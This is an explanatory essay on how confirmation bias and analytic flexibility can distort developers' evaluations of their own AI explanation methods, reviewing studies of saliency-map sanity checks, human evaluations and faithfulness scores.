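# Confirmation bias when developers evaluate their own AI explanations, and the case for independent evaluators

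## Why developers judge their own explanations, and what can go wrong

Explainable AI is research that aims to show people why an AI model produced a given output. Most of these models are neural networks, which use millions or billions of learned numbers to turn an input into an output. Nobody can find the reason for an output by reading those numbers directly, so researchers write separate software, called an explainer. It takes the model and produces something a person can understand, such as a coloured picture or a label for one part of the network.

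The people who build the model or the explainer usually also judge the explanations. The obvious worry about this developer-led evaluation is that they may judge too kindly. An obvious remedy is to use an independent evaluator, meaning a person or body that did not build the model or explainer being tested and gains nothing from a particular result. It is much less clear how strong the evidence for this bias is, or how well independent evaluation corrects it.

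### No answer key

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow "cow". One common explainer produces a saliency map, a type of heatmap. For each pixel, it computes how much the model's score for "cow" would change if that pixel changed slightly, then overlays bright colours on the sensitive regions of the photograph. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that such a map holds only for that exact image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

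Suppose a model labels a photo "cow", and a heatmap meant to show which pixels the model used highlights the cow. Anyone who can recognise a cow can check the label. Checking the heatmap requires knowing which pixels the model really used, and people wanted the explainer because they did not know that. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) list this missing ground truth among the field's basic difficulties in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same point about real data sets in general. They come without correct explanations, so researchers fall back on indirect measures or human judgment, both of which can mislead.

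Developers end up judging their own explanations in large part because there is no answer key that a neutral marker could use. Evaluating explanations with other people is also difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) note in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that experiments with people take time, money and ethics approval, which may be more than a machine learning researcher can manage. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) remark in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that domain experts are hard to assemble, especially ones who are not already working on the tool. Developers already have the model and the code, and they have a paper to finish, so it is easier to do the evaluation themselves.

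### Looking right and being right

Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse, but an explanation can have either one without the other. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026), a study of models that detect slanted news, defines plausibility as agreement with human judgment, meaning that an expert would have picked out the same words or pixels. It defines faithfulness as agreement with the model's actual computation, meaning that the model relied on those words or pixels to reach its output.

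With the cow and the meadow there are four possibilities.

| What the model used | The explainer | Where the heatmap lights up | What a viewer who goes by looks may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cow | works | the cow | Model and explainer are both fine. True. |
| The cow | fails | the meadow | The model is bad. False. |
| The meadow | works | the meadow | The explainer is bad. False: the model is. |
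| The meadow | fails | the cow, by luck | Model and explainer are both fine. False twice over. |

Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate these combinations with a pair of heatmaps, and they mark only one combination, where model and explainer both work, as a case in which judging by eye leads to the right answer. When the heatmap looks odd, the viewer can't tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault. When it looks good, the viewer suspects neither, which is worse if the model is in fact using the meadow. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) repeat a point from earlier work that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. Some heatmaps even resemble the output of a plain edge detector, which does not use the model at all.

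The problem extends beyond images to language models, which can explain their own answers in fluent prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes these self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. This is partly because developers optimise the models to give coherent and helpful replies. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Technical vocabulary may convince a layperson that a diagnosis is sound, even though a doctor would spot the bad reasoning.

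### Confirmation bias, and two things it is not

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that support what one already believes, often without intent. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological evidence, Nickerson (1998) emphasizes this lack of intent. Psychologists generally use the term for something less conscious than a defence lawyer deliberately building a one-sided case.

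In the classic demonstration, Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and the experimenter told them after each set whether it obeyed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four sets obeyed the rule, and she announced that it was to keep adding two. The actual rule was "three numbers in increasing order". More sets like hers could not have exposed the mistake, because any three numbers that go up by two are in increasing order.

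Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The 22 had tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing, while the six had tried an average of eight. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. After students heard that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in more than half the cases.

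The psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that Wason's experiment did not show what the students were trying to do. A student who writes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to confirm "add two" or to eliminate "even numbers". According to Nickerson, Wason replied with new analyses and experiments, in which some participants clearly understood the idea of falsifying a hypothesis and many did not. Wetherick's objection also applies to anyone who infers motives from a list of published tests.

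The students had no stake in "add two" being right, so their confirmation bias did not come from a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the result, such as a publication or a sale. A stake can also distort judgment without confirmation bias. For example, a vendor may know that its heatmaps are poor and still promote them. The two can also work together. Nickerson distinguishes a motivated form of the bias, in which people protect a belief they wish to keep, from an unmotivated form, and considers both well documented. Lack of skill is a separate problem. A researcher who has never learned to include a control condition will run bad tests of everyone's methods, including rivals', and the errors need not favour anyone.

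A developer may suffer from all of these at once, and a published paper will rarely show which one distorted the evaluation. Nickerson concedes that even deliberate and unwitting selection are hard to tell apart in practice. But the remedy depends on the cause. An outside evaluator has no stake in the explanation's success but may still test only the cases they expect to succeed, as Wason's students did without having such a stake.

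### Where the bias can get in

Confirmation bias can enter when developers choose what to test. Someone who believes that a heatmap shows what the model used will tend to try it on photographs where they expect it to highlight the animal. Like the guess 8, 10, 12 in Wason's 2-4-6 task, these tests can give the expected result even if the belief is wrong. A cow on a beach, or a meadow with no cow, would be more informative, because the model should respond differently depending on whether it relies on the animal or the background. Developers can also compare their method with a weak competitor. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that asked people to choose between the new method and a clearly worse alternative, with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

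Confirmation bias can enter when someone interprets a result. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson describes, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her performance above grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below. Heatmaps leave at least as much room for interpretation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares two explainers, one of which traces the outlines of objects more neatly. It describes judging that explainer better for its neatness as confirmation bias, because a neat outline is no evidence of what the model was using.

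The textbook defines confirmation bias more narrowly than psychologists do, as checking an explanation against what humans think the correct answer would be without investigating what the model relied on. This mistake confuses plausibility with faithfulness, and a person with no prior attachment to the method could make it. Papers on explainable AI use the term both ways, often without specifying which.

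Developers also choose which results to report. A paper has room for only a handful of heatmaps, and Dembinsky and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues both warn of cherry-picking. The selection need not be cynical, because memory can also bias it. In one study that Nickerson cites, people recalled evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. Preregistration, a public and dated plan made before the data come in, is partly meant to prevent this kind of selection. Selection also affects whole literatures. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) predicted that only the explanation styles with top scores would be published, that other researchers would copy them, and that the field would drift towards whatever suits human habits of mind.

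A biased procedure can still reach a correct conclusion. Nickerson recounts that Arthur Eddington tested Einstein's theory with noisy photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse and used the theory itself to decide which ones to count. Better measurements later confirmed the theory. Similarly, an explainer may work even if its developers tested it in a biased way, so evidence of bias is a reason to test it again.

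### Who has shown that developers do this?

So far this is general psychology applied to a new setting. Dembinsky and colleagues make the specific claim about developers in one sentence: "human evaluation, especially through the system's developers, is prone to confirmation bias". In support, they cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper and the 2018 printing of Lipton's.

In a position paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure interpretability, and that current practice rests largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They see some value in this notion, since people are the right judges and a method that seems sensible to them has passed a first test. But intuition isn't enough to tell which of two sensible-looking methods is better. The paper contains no experiment, and it discusses neither confirmation bias nor developers as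 judges. The closest it comes is a remark that domain experts, as users of explanations, may prefer a model that confirms facts they already know.

Lipton argues that "interpretability" covers several different ideas, and he cautions against explanations that researchers fit to a model after the fact, especially when they tune the explanations to satisfy subjective demands. Researchers who do this might, "deliberately or not", optimise an algorithm to produce misleading but plausible explanations. He compares this with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination. The unintentional case could be something very like confirmation bias on the developer's part, but Lipton does not name it and offers no data to support his warning.

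Both cited papers are conceptual, and neither reports a measurement of the bias. The sentence in Dembinsky and colleagues is a sensible inference from them, but the citations are not empirical evidence for it.

Researchers have measured related biases in recruited participants who had not built the explanations they judged. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw a model's prediction together with an explanation tended to believe the prediction even when it was wrong. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) found that which explainers performed best changed after controlling for what the human evaluators already believed. The closest evidence on people who helped build the methods comes from Suh and colleagues, who cite an earlier study to say that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they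 helped to craft. Overconfidence is related to confirmation bias, but an overconfident person doesn't necessarily slant a test.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give a different reason for distrusting developers, one that does not depend on bias. Borrowing from Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves, they argue that AI researchers build explanations that suit AI researchers. The people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what a nurse or a loan applicant would find clear. Miller and colleagues recommend drawing on psychological research on explanation and testing on the intended users.

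### What researchers do in practice

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three kinds, and most later reviews start from their list.

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. If the explainer should help doctors with diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the researcher counts the errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output.
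- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formula stands in for quality, such as the length of the explanation, or how far the model's score falls when the experimenter blanks out the bright pixels.

They say the formulas work best once someone has already shown, in tests with people, that the general type of explanation is useful. They also ask that claims match the tests behind them, so that nobody claims an explanation helps doctors based only on a formula.

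Tests with people can show that an explanation is clear or useful, but participants know no more than anyone else about what the model computed. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness, and that most studies in the field compare the proposed explanation with no explanation. A developer who runs that comparison can therefore expect a favorable result. A stricter design gives the control group a random or irrelevant "placebo" explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any explanation.

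Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve major computer science conferences, 312 of which introduced a method for explaining models. One in three of those 312 relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, and one in five included a study with users. The first figure is more troubling for anyone worried about developers judging their own explanations, because those papers were evaluated only with examples their authors chose.

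Suh and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, searched much more widely and found a much lower rate of human evaluation. Working with a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people. They read those by hand, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had run a human evaluation. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the total.

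The 0.7% is probably too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview", but left out "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own news account quotes Suh as having expected 30% or 40%, and a result that far below expectation is a reason to check the search terms. Suh and colleagues allow for error, noting that the rate would be only 7% even if they were off by a factor of ten. The denominators also differ, since Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method at leading conferences. Their one in five is the better guide to what developers of explainers do, at least up to 2020.

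The same paper makes a smaller error about a light scan by Miller and colleagues of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop's reading list. Miller and colleagues' table shows that four of the 17 on-topic papers had evaluations based on human behavioural studies, but Suh and colleagues write that the scan found no empirical testing in any of the 23. The error may have come from a remark beside the table, where Miller and colleagues write that serious experiments were not under way. It happens to favour the argument Suh and colleagues were making.

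Their manual review of the papers is more reliable and useful than the headline percentage. Of the 237 papers whose wording suggested tests with people, 109 included no such tests. Some of these claimed that their method was explainable by design and therefore needed no experiment. Of the 128 that did test with people, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three domain experts. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise or relationship to the authors.

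## Heatmaps and plots judged by eye

Students in Wason's experiment were told when they announced a wrong rule. People who judge heatmaps by eye get no such correction unless someone devises a test that a bad heatmap can fail. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests, and researchers were still running one of them in November 2026.

### Two ways to break a model

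If a heatmap shows what a model learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. For their first test, Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights, the numbers a network learns in training, with random ones. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the image. After each step, they redrew the heatmap for the same photograph and compared it with the original heatmap. Inception v3 took 17 steps, after which nothing it had learned remained.

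For the second test they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled "7", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. Nothing in its training linked the shape of a 0 to the label "0", so its heatmap for a 0 should look quite different from a properly trained network's.

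The first test split the explainers as follows.

| Explainer | How it draws the heatmap | As the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Measures sensitivity at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarse map | Changed |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer | Barely changed |
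| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map | Barely changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value | Outline stayed, signs scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients over faded copies of the image, then multiplies by the image | Outline stayed, signs scrambled |

Integrated Gradients, which gives each pixel a positive or negative score, is the strongest case against judging heatmaps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues randomized a model's layers from the top down and compared how the maps from before and after ranked the pixels, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the signs were kept, but stayed high if they were ignored. With the signs ignored, a viewer could still make out the bird in the example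 photograph after several steps of randomization. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed.

The label test gave similar results. The gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as positive evidence in a network trained only on shuffled labels.

### Why an outline convinces

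An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues put its output beside saliency maps of the same photographs, and some of the maps look very similar to it.

One reason is that Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the image, so its shapes carry over to the heatmap whatever the model computes. Another is that many image networks slide small filters across the picture, with a unit at each position that switches on only if the result is positive. Adebayo and colleagues worked through the simplest case, a single 3-by-3 filter whose outputs add up to the score. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of plain sky, so every pixel there gets the same value, but it changes along the edge of a wing, so the edge stands out. This happens even when the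 filter weights are random.

Photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception v3, tend to show one centred object, so many of the edges belong to that object. Someone who expects the model to have used the bird in a photograph sees a crisp bird in the heatmap and takes it as confirmation. Checking more photographs doesn't help, because each one produces another crisp animal.

Adebayo and colleagues write that here "the human observer is at risk of confirmation bias", but they tested no observers. Their experiments show that a convincing heatmap can be almost independent of the model, so people cannot tell a working explainer from a broken one just by looking at its heatmaps. The paper has no data on whether the developers of Guided Backprop had fooled themselves in this way.

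One of the testers also had some stake in the results. Been Kim, who co-wrote the Doshi-Velez and Kim paper, had helped invent SmoothGrad, one of the explainers under test. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image, and its maps changed substantially in the label test, as they should.

### Objections, some from inventors

Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, objected in 2018 that their method passes the weight test if the tester keeps the signs of its scores. They were replying to an earlier paper by four of the researchers who wrote *Sanity Checks*. The full version of *Sanity Checks* reports results with and without signs. The remaining dispute is over which version matters, since the signs don't help people who look at heatmaps that show only strength.

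Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a deeper problem with the tests. Some used images of a single white digit on a black background. A good heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, and one for a random network may do the same, since the picture contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps can then match even though the explainer works well.

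Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew what a heatmap should highlight, and in which a random network's heatmap should look different. In one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group, which included the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed. They accept that an explainer should depend on the model, but argue that a carefully run test may be too weak to tell one explainer from another. They support this with example heatmaps, so the reader is again judging by eye, but this time knows what the heatmap should highlight.

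Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. To measure faithfulness, they blurred the patches that each explainer rated highest in 1,000 photographs and recorded how far the model's score fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output score back through the network, did much better on this test than the plain gradient, but they do worse than it when the tester randomises the model's weights.

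They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that noise scores well. The randomisation tests often use the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch and contains the factor

(2 × covariance + c) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + c),

where c is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the index is close to its minimum. A program that ignored the model and printed random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which may flatter them.

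The other reason is that a partly randomised network is still partly trained. When Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers, the lower layers still responded strongly to a golf ball or the outline of a fish and weakly to grass or a lake's surface. Random weights in the upper layers rarely reverse such differences. By their formula, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group contributes more to the next unit in only about 3% of random draws. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure, and an explainer whose heatmap changed completely might be the worse one. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explainer at all, but that nobody should use it to rank explainers that pass.

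At least four of the six authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in discrediting a test on which it does badly. That is a reason to check their argument, and its theorems are easy to check. Yona and Greenfeld, who invented neither of the methods they tested, had already reached a compatible conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), however, supports the original finding. In its tests, every image explainer that left the gradients unmodified, unlike Guided Backprop, responded to randomised weights.

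Once a test is public, developers can also design for it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a step to gradient × input and LRP. The step compares the gradients for all possible labels and blanks out pixels that seem irrelevant. The altered versions pass the checks, but the paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves the maps as well.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

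Developers now run the weight test on their own explainers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to argue that a new model's built-in heatmaps show what the model relies on. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test more cautiously, citing Binder and colleagues and calling it a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but drops the structural similarity index. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, describes both 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient, which seems the right reading of the evidence.

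Whether a heatmap passes a randomisation test still depends on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a new model's built-in heatmap barely changed under randomisation by one measure, with a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical. By another measure it changed almost completely. The most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original by 0.109, when chance alone would give 0.10. The paper concludes that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps. Two other explainers in the comparison also combined a very high cosine similarity with worsening overlap, but for those, the paper advises caution about their good results on other tests. The paper may be right to treat them differently, since their cosine similarity was even closer to 1, but a developer is badly placed to make that kind of judgment.

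SmoothGrad's record on the weight test is also now mixed. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, ran the test on 40 images of apple leaves and counted SmoothGrad's result as a partial failure. After the final classifier and the layer below it were randomised, SmoothGrad's map still had a correlation of 0.81 with its original, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 only when earlier layers were randomised too. SmoothGrad had also pointed at the diseased patches more often than Grad-CAM, so anyone who judged by that alone would have thought it the better explainer.

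Some fields have hardly adopted such checks. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), papers that apply heatmaps to detecting AI-generated images typically show a few maps as illustration. Readers then can't tell an informative map from one that would highlight the same part of any picture.

### Researchers who caught themselves

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) report the bias in themselves. While preparing a study in which a language model answered questions about short passages and a heatmap marked the words that mattered, they looked over heatmaps from two explainers, Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP. They considered a heatmap high in quality when it marked the words they would have marked themselves, and were "disappointed and frustrated" when it didn't. They call this "explanation confirmation bias" and say that they "displayed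 the same bias" they suspected in their participants.

Pafla and colleagues' report is good evidence that they made the mistake, since people rarely invent confessions that make them look careless. It also shows that training in the subject does not prevent the mistake. It can't show how common the mistake is among researchers, or how large. Pafla and colleagues kept no record of ratings that an outsider could compare with a measure of faithfulness, and they described the episode afterwards, when they already had a name for it.

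Pafla and colleagues' experience is limited as evidence about developers for two reasons. They had set up and run explainers that other people had invented. Their bias also did not consistently favour the explainers, since they were disappointed when a map failed to match their expectations. Judging an explainer by whether it matches one's expectations is a different fault from judging it too kindly, but it leads to overly kind judgements when a developer has already tuned the explainer until its maps look right.

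Pafla and colleagues may have shown the same preference when they cut the machine heatmaps to the top 15 words, hoping to make them more "human-like". Human volunteers had highlighted about 15 words per passage, while the explainers spread their scores across the whole text. The cut made the comparison tidier but hid part of the explainers' output.

Their main experiment gives a reason to distrust such preferences. They asked 136 people to decide whether the model's answers were right, when half of them were wrong. Participants found human highlighting more helpful than the machine heatmaps. But those who saw Integrated Gradients, which got the lowest helpfulness ratings, judged 81% of answers correctly (97 of 120), compared with 72% for those who saw human highlighting and 79% for those who saw no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant. There was stronger evidence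 that people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. Pafla and colleagues had predicted that explanations would beat simple controls, such as highlighting only the answer. Any bias they had about the heatmaps did not stop them from reporting that the explanations mostly failed to do so.

### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the study that comes closest to ordinary model building. It concerns people who build models for a living and use plots to check them. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and Microsoft Research, first interviewed six data scientists about what goes wrong in their work and listed six common problems, such as badly filled-in missing values. They then watched eleven other data scientists work with a data set, a trained model and one of two explainers.

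The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had tampered with the data. For instance, they replaced the true age with 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. One explainer was a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up separate contributions from each input, such as age or education, so that a person can plot each one. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

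On average the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the eleven noticed the odd spike at 38. Yet the participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and reasoned, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and wrote "All's good!" But the false ages were in the data, so the test was bound to agree with SHAP and could not have exposed the error. Others trusted the explainers because these tools were popular and publicly available.

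In a larger survey, Kaur and colleagues analysed answers from 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real explanations. The others saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. The researchers had preregistered eight outcomes and the comparisons they would make.

People who saw the scrambling were less confident that the model was reasonable. But as far as the survey could detect, they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicion, and did not rate the model as less ready for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable rating for deployment. With around 50 people in each group, the survey could have missed small differences.

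Their written answers show that many relied on intuition from earlier projects, while others came up with a story to explain whatever the plot showed. One participant who saw scrambled SHAP explanations wrote that being married and of "white race indicates high income which makes actual sense". Another, with four years of experience, saw no signs of a problem in the scrambled version. Sceptical participants tended to ask for more tests before deployment. In an analysis that was not preregistered, participants with more experience gave lower deployment ratings, so at least some practitioners seem to become more cautious with experience.

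It's hard to say how much of this was confirmation bias. Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately say what the scores on the single-prediction plots meant, and about half did not understand them at all. People who can't read a plot will accept a scrambled one whether or not they want it to be right. The stories they told are typical of confirmation bias, but they would also come naturally to someone who was guessing.

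Participants read the GAM plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, which Kaur and colleagues count in favour of GAMs. Their co-author Rich Caruana had earlier published work on using GAMs to predict pneumonia risk, so someone without that history should repeat this comparison.

### When beliefs decide which explainer wins

If people judge explanations by what they already believe, a study may rank the wrong explainer first. González and colleagues tested this with paid online crowd workers. A language model answered questions by picking words out of a passage. Either the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients then highlighted the ten most important words.

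In the first experiment, 123 workers had to predict which words the model would pick, whether or not the answer was right. This common test is weak when the model is good, because a person can ignore the explanation, answer the question and usually match the model's answer. So González and colleagues added a model that chose answers in a way no sensible person would. It found the last word of the question and picked the first place where that word appeared in the passage. They also added adversarial passages, which contain a decoy sentence that can fool a model but seldom fools a person.

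In the second experiment, 48 workers saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. Earlier studies had mostly paired a good model with an obviously bad one. González and colleagues also paired the good model with a middling one, which made mistakes but still behaved roughly as people expect.

| Task | Condition | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
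|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's answer | Good model | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Predict the model's answer | Good model, decoy sentences | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Predict the model's answer | Last-word model | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Predict the model's answer | Last-word model, decoy sentences | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Choose the better model | Good against last-word | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Choose the better model | Good against middling | 0.85 | 0.52 |

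The numbers are the share of correct responses. A researcher who had tested only the good model, or only the easy pairing, would have concluded that Integrated Gradients was slightly better. The plain gradient scored higher with the last-word model. In the harder choice between models, people using Integrated Gradients scored 0.52, where chance is 0.50.

Without any explanation, workers predicted the last-word model's answer 16% of the time, even though they saw its actual output after every attempt. They gave the correct answer to the question three times as often. Both explainers helped them a great deal, which suggests that explanations can move people away from their prior beliefs if the task gives them a reason to abandon those beliefs.

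The experiments do not show which explainer is more faithful. About half of the comments on Integrated Gradients in the harder pairing complained about irrelevant words, but the model may have used those words. González and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer might find them more useful than a crowd worker did.

### Developers and other people

None of these studies examined how developers judge explanations that come from their own explainer or describe their own model. Adebayo and colleagues tested software, as did their critics, and González and colleagues observed crowd workers. Kaur and colleagues observed model builders, but the builders worked with the researchers' model and ready-made explainers. Pafla and colleagues informally observed themselves using explainers that other people had invented.

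The claim that developers are prone to this bias is therefore an extrapolation. Professionals with nothing at stake accepted scrambled explanations, and researchers who knew about the problem still rated heatmaps by how well they matched their own expectations. Developers would avoid the bias only if building something made people judge it more strictly. That could happen to some extent, since a developer who had cleaned the census data might have spotted the false 38s at once. But the developer would also have more reason to want the plot to look right, and these studies did not measure which effect is larger. A simple direct test would be to show developers a mixture of heatmaps from their own explainer, some for the trained model and some for a randomised copy, and ask them which are which.

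## How the choice of settings or model can decide the result

Researchers who don't trust their own judgment of an explanation can compute a score instead. The score doesn't depend directly on who invented the explainer, but wishful thinking can still influence which formula the researchers choose, its settings and the model they run it on. Each of these choices can change which explainer scores best or which explanation the researchers report.

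Analytic flexibility, which statisticians usually call "researcher degrees of freedom", is the freedom to choose among several defensible data sets, settings, models or measures. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) gives everyday examples from medical research, such as how to treat missing values or whether to merge small groups of patients, and notes that neither theory nor published guidance can usually identify the best option. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such choices also multiply in studies of AI systems. Four choices with three options each allow 81 versions of the same study.

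A researcher can misuse this freedom without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose she tests an explainer she invented against two rivals, and it comes last. That surprises her, so she looks for a fault in the test and finds one, because every setting has known drawbacks. She changes the setting, her explainer comes first, and she stops looking. If it had come first in the original test, she would never have looked for the fault. She can defend each decision, but she chose when to stop checking based on the result.

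A developer who compares her explainer with two others in several settings may see hers win by luck alone. If the three were equally good and their order in each setting were random, hers would come first a third of the time. Over four unrelated settings, it would have an 80% chance of winning at least once. Real settings are related, so the true chance is lower, but she needs only one winning setting to report.

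Developers of explainers can't find out which setting was right, because they have no known correct explanations to check against. A weather forecaster choosing between settings could wait a day and see which had given the right forecast.

### How a faithfulness score is made

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) studied faithfulness scores because these scores are popular and have at least three settings to choose. The usual procedure for a heatmap has four steps.

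1. Sort the pixels into groups of equal size, starting with those the heatmap rates most important.
2. Replace the first group with something uninformative, such as random noise, and run the model on the altered picture.
3. Replace the second group as well and run the model again, and so on until none of the original pixels remain.
4. Plot the model's output after each step and summarise the curve in one number, often the area under it.

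Lower scores are better because, if the heatmap is faithful, the first groups removed contain what the model relied on, so the curve drops at once and the area under it is small. A poor heatmap ranks unimportant pixels first, so the curve stays high for longer.

The procedure leaves several choices open.

- Group size: small groups require many runs of the model, and changing only a few pixels at a time can sometimes fool a network by itself. Large groups give a coarse curve.
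- Replacement: researchers use noise, blurring or plain black, among other things. Black is a poor choice for pictures with a black background, because it may change nothing.
- Summary: some researchers use the area under the curve, while others calculate how closely the model's outputs track the heatmap's values.
- Rescaling: explainers produce values in very different ranges, and researchers may or may not adjust them to a common scale.
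- Order and stopping point: some versions start with the least important pixels, and some stop once the model changes its answer.

The replacement for the missing pixels is a particular problem because a picture half full of noise is unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's output may change because the picture is strange, even if the missing pixels did not matter. Researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the strange picture from the effect of losing those pixels. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) cites five earlier studies as evidence that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to settings such as group size and replacement.

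### From last place to first

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared three explainers on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The explainers were LRP, the plain gradient (here called Saliency), and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that runs the model on many partly hidden copies of the image. They scored the explainers once with random noise as the replacement and once with blurring, both common in published work.

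| Explainer | Score with noise | Place | Score with blurring | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 3rd | 19.31 | 1st |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 1st | 22.96 | 2nd |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 2nd | 24.87 | 3rd |

LRP moves from last to first. Saliency beats Kernel SHAP both times, so the comparison is not completely arbitrary. But one paper could rank LRP as the most faithful of the three methods and another could rank it as the least faithful, even if both used a normal test and reported the result correctly.

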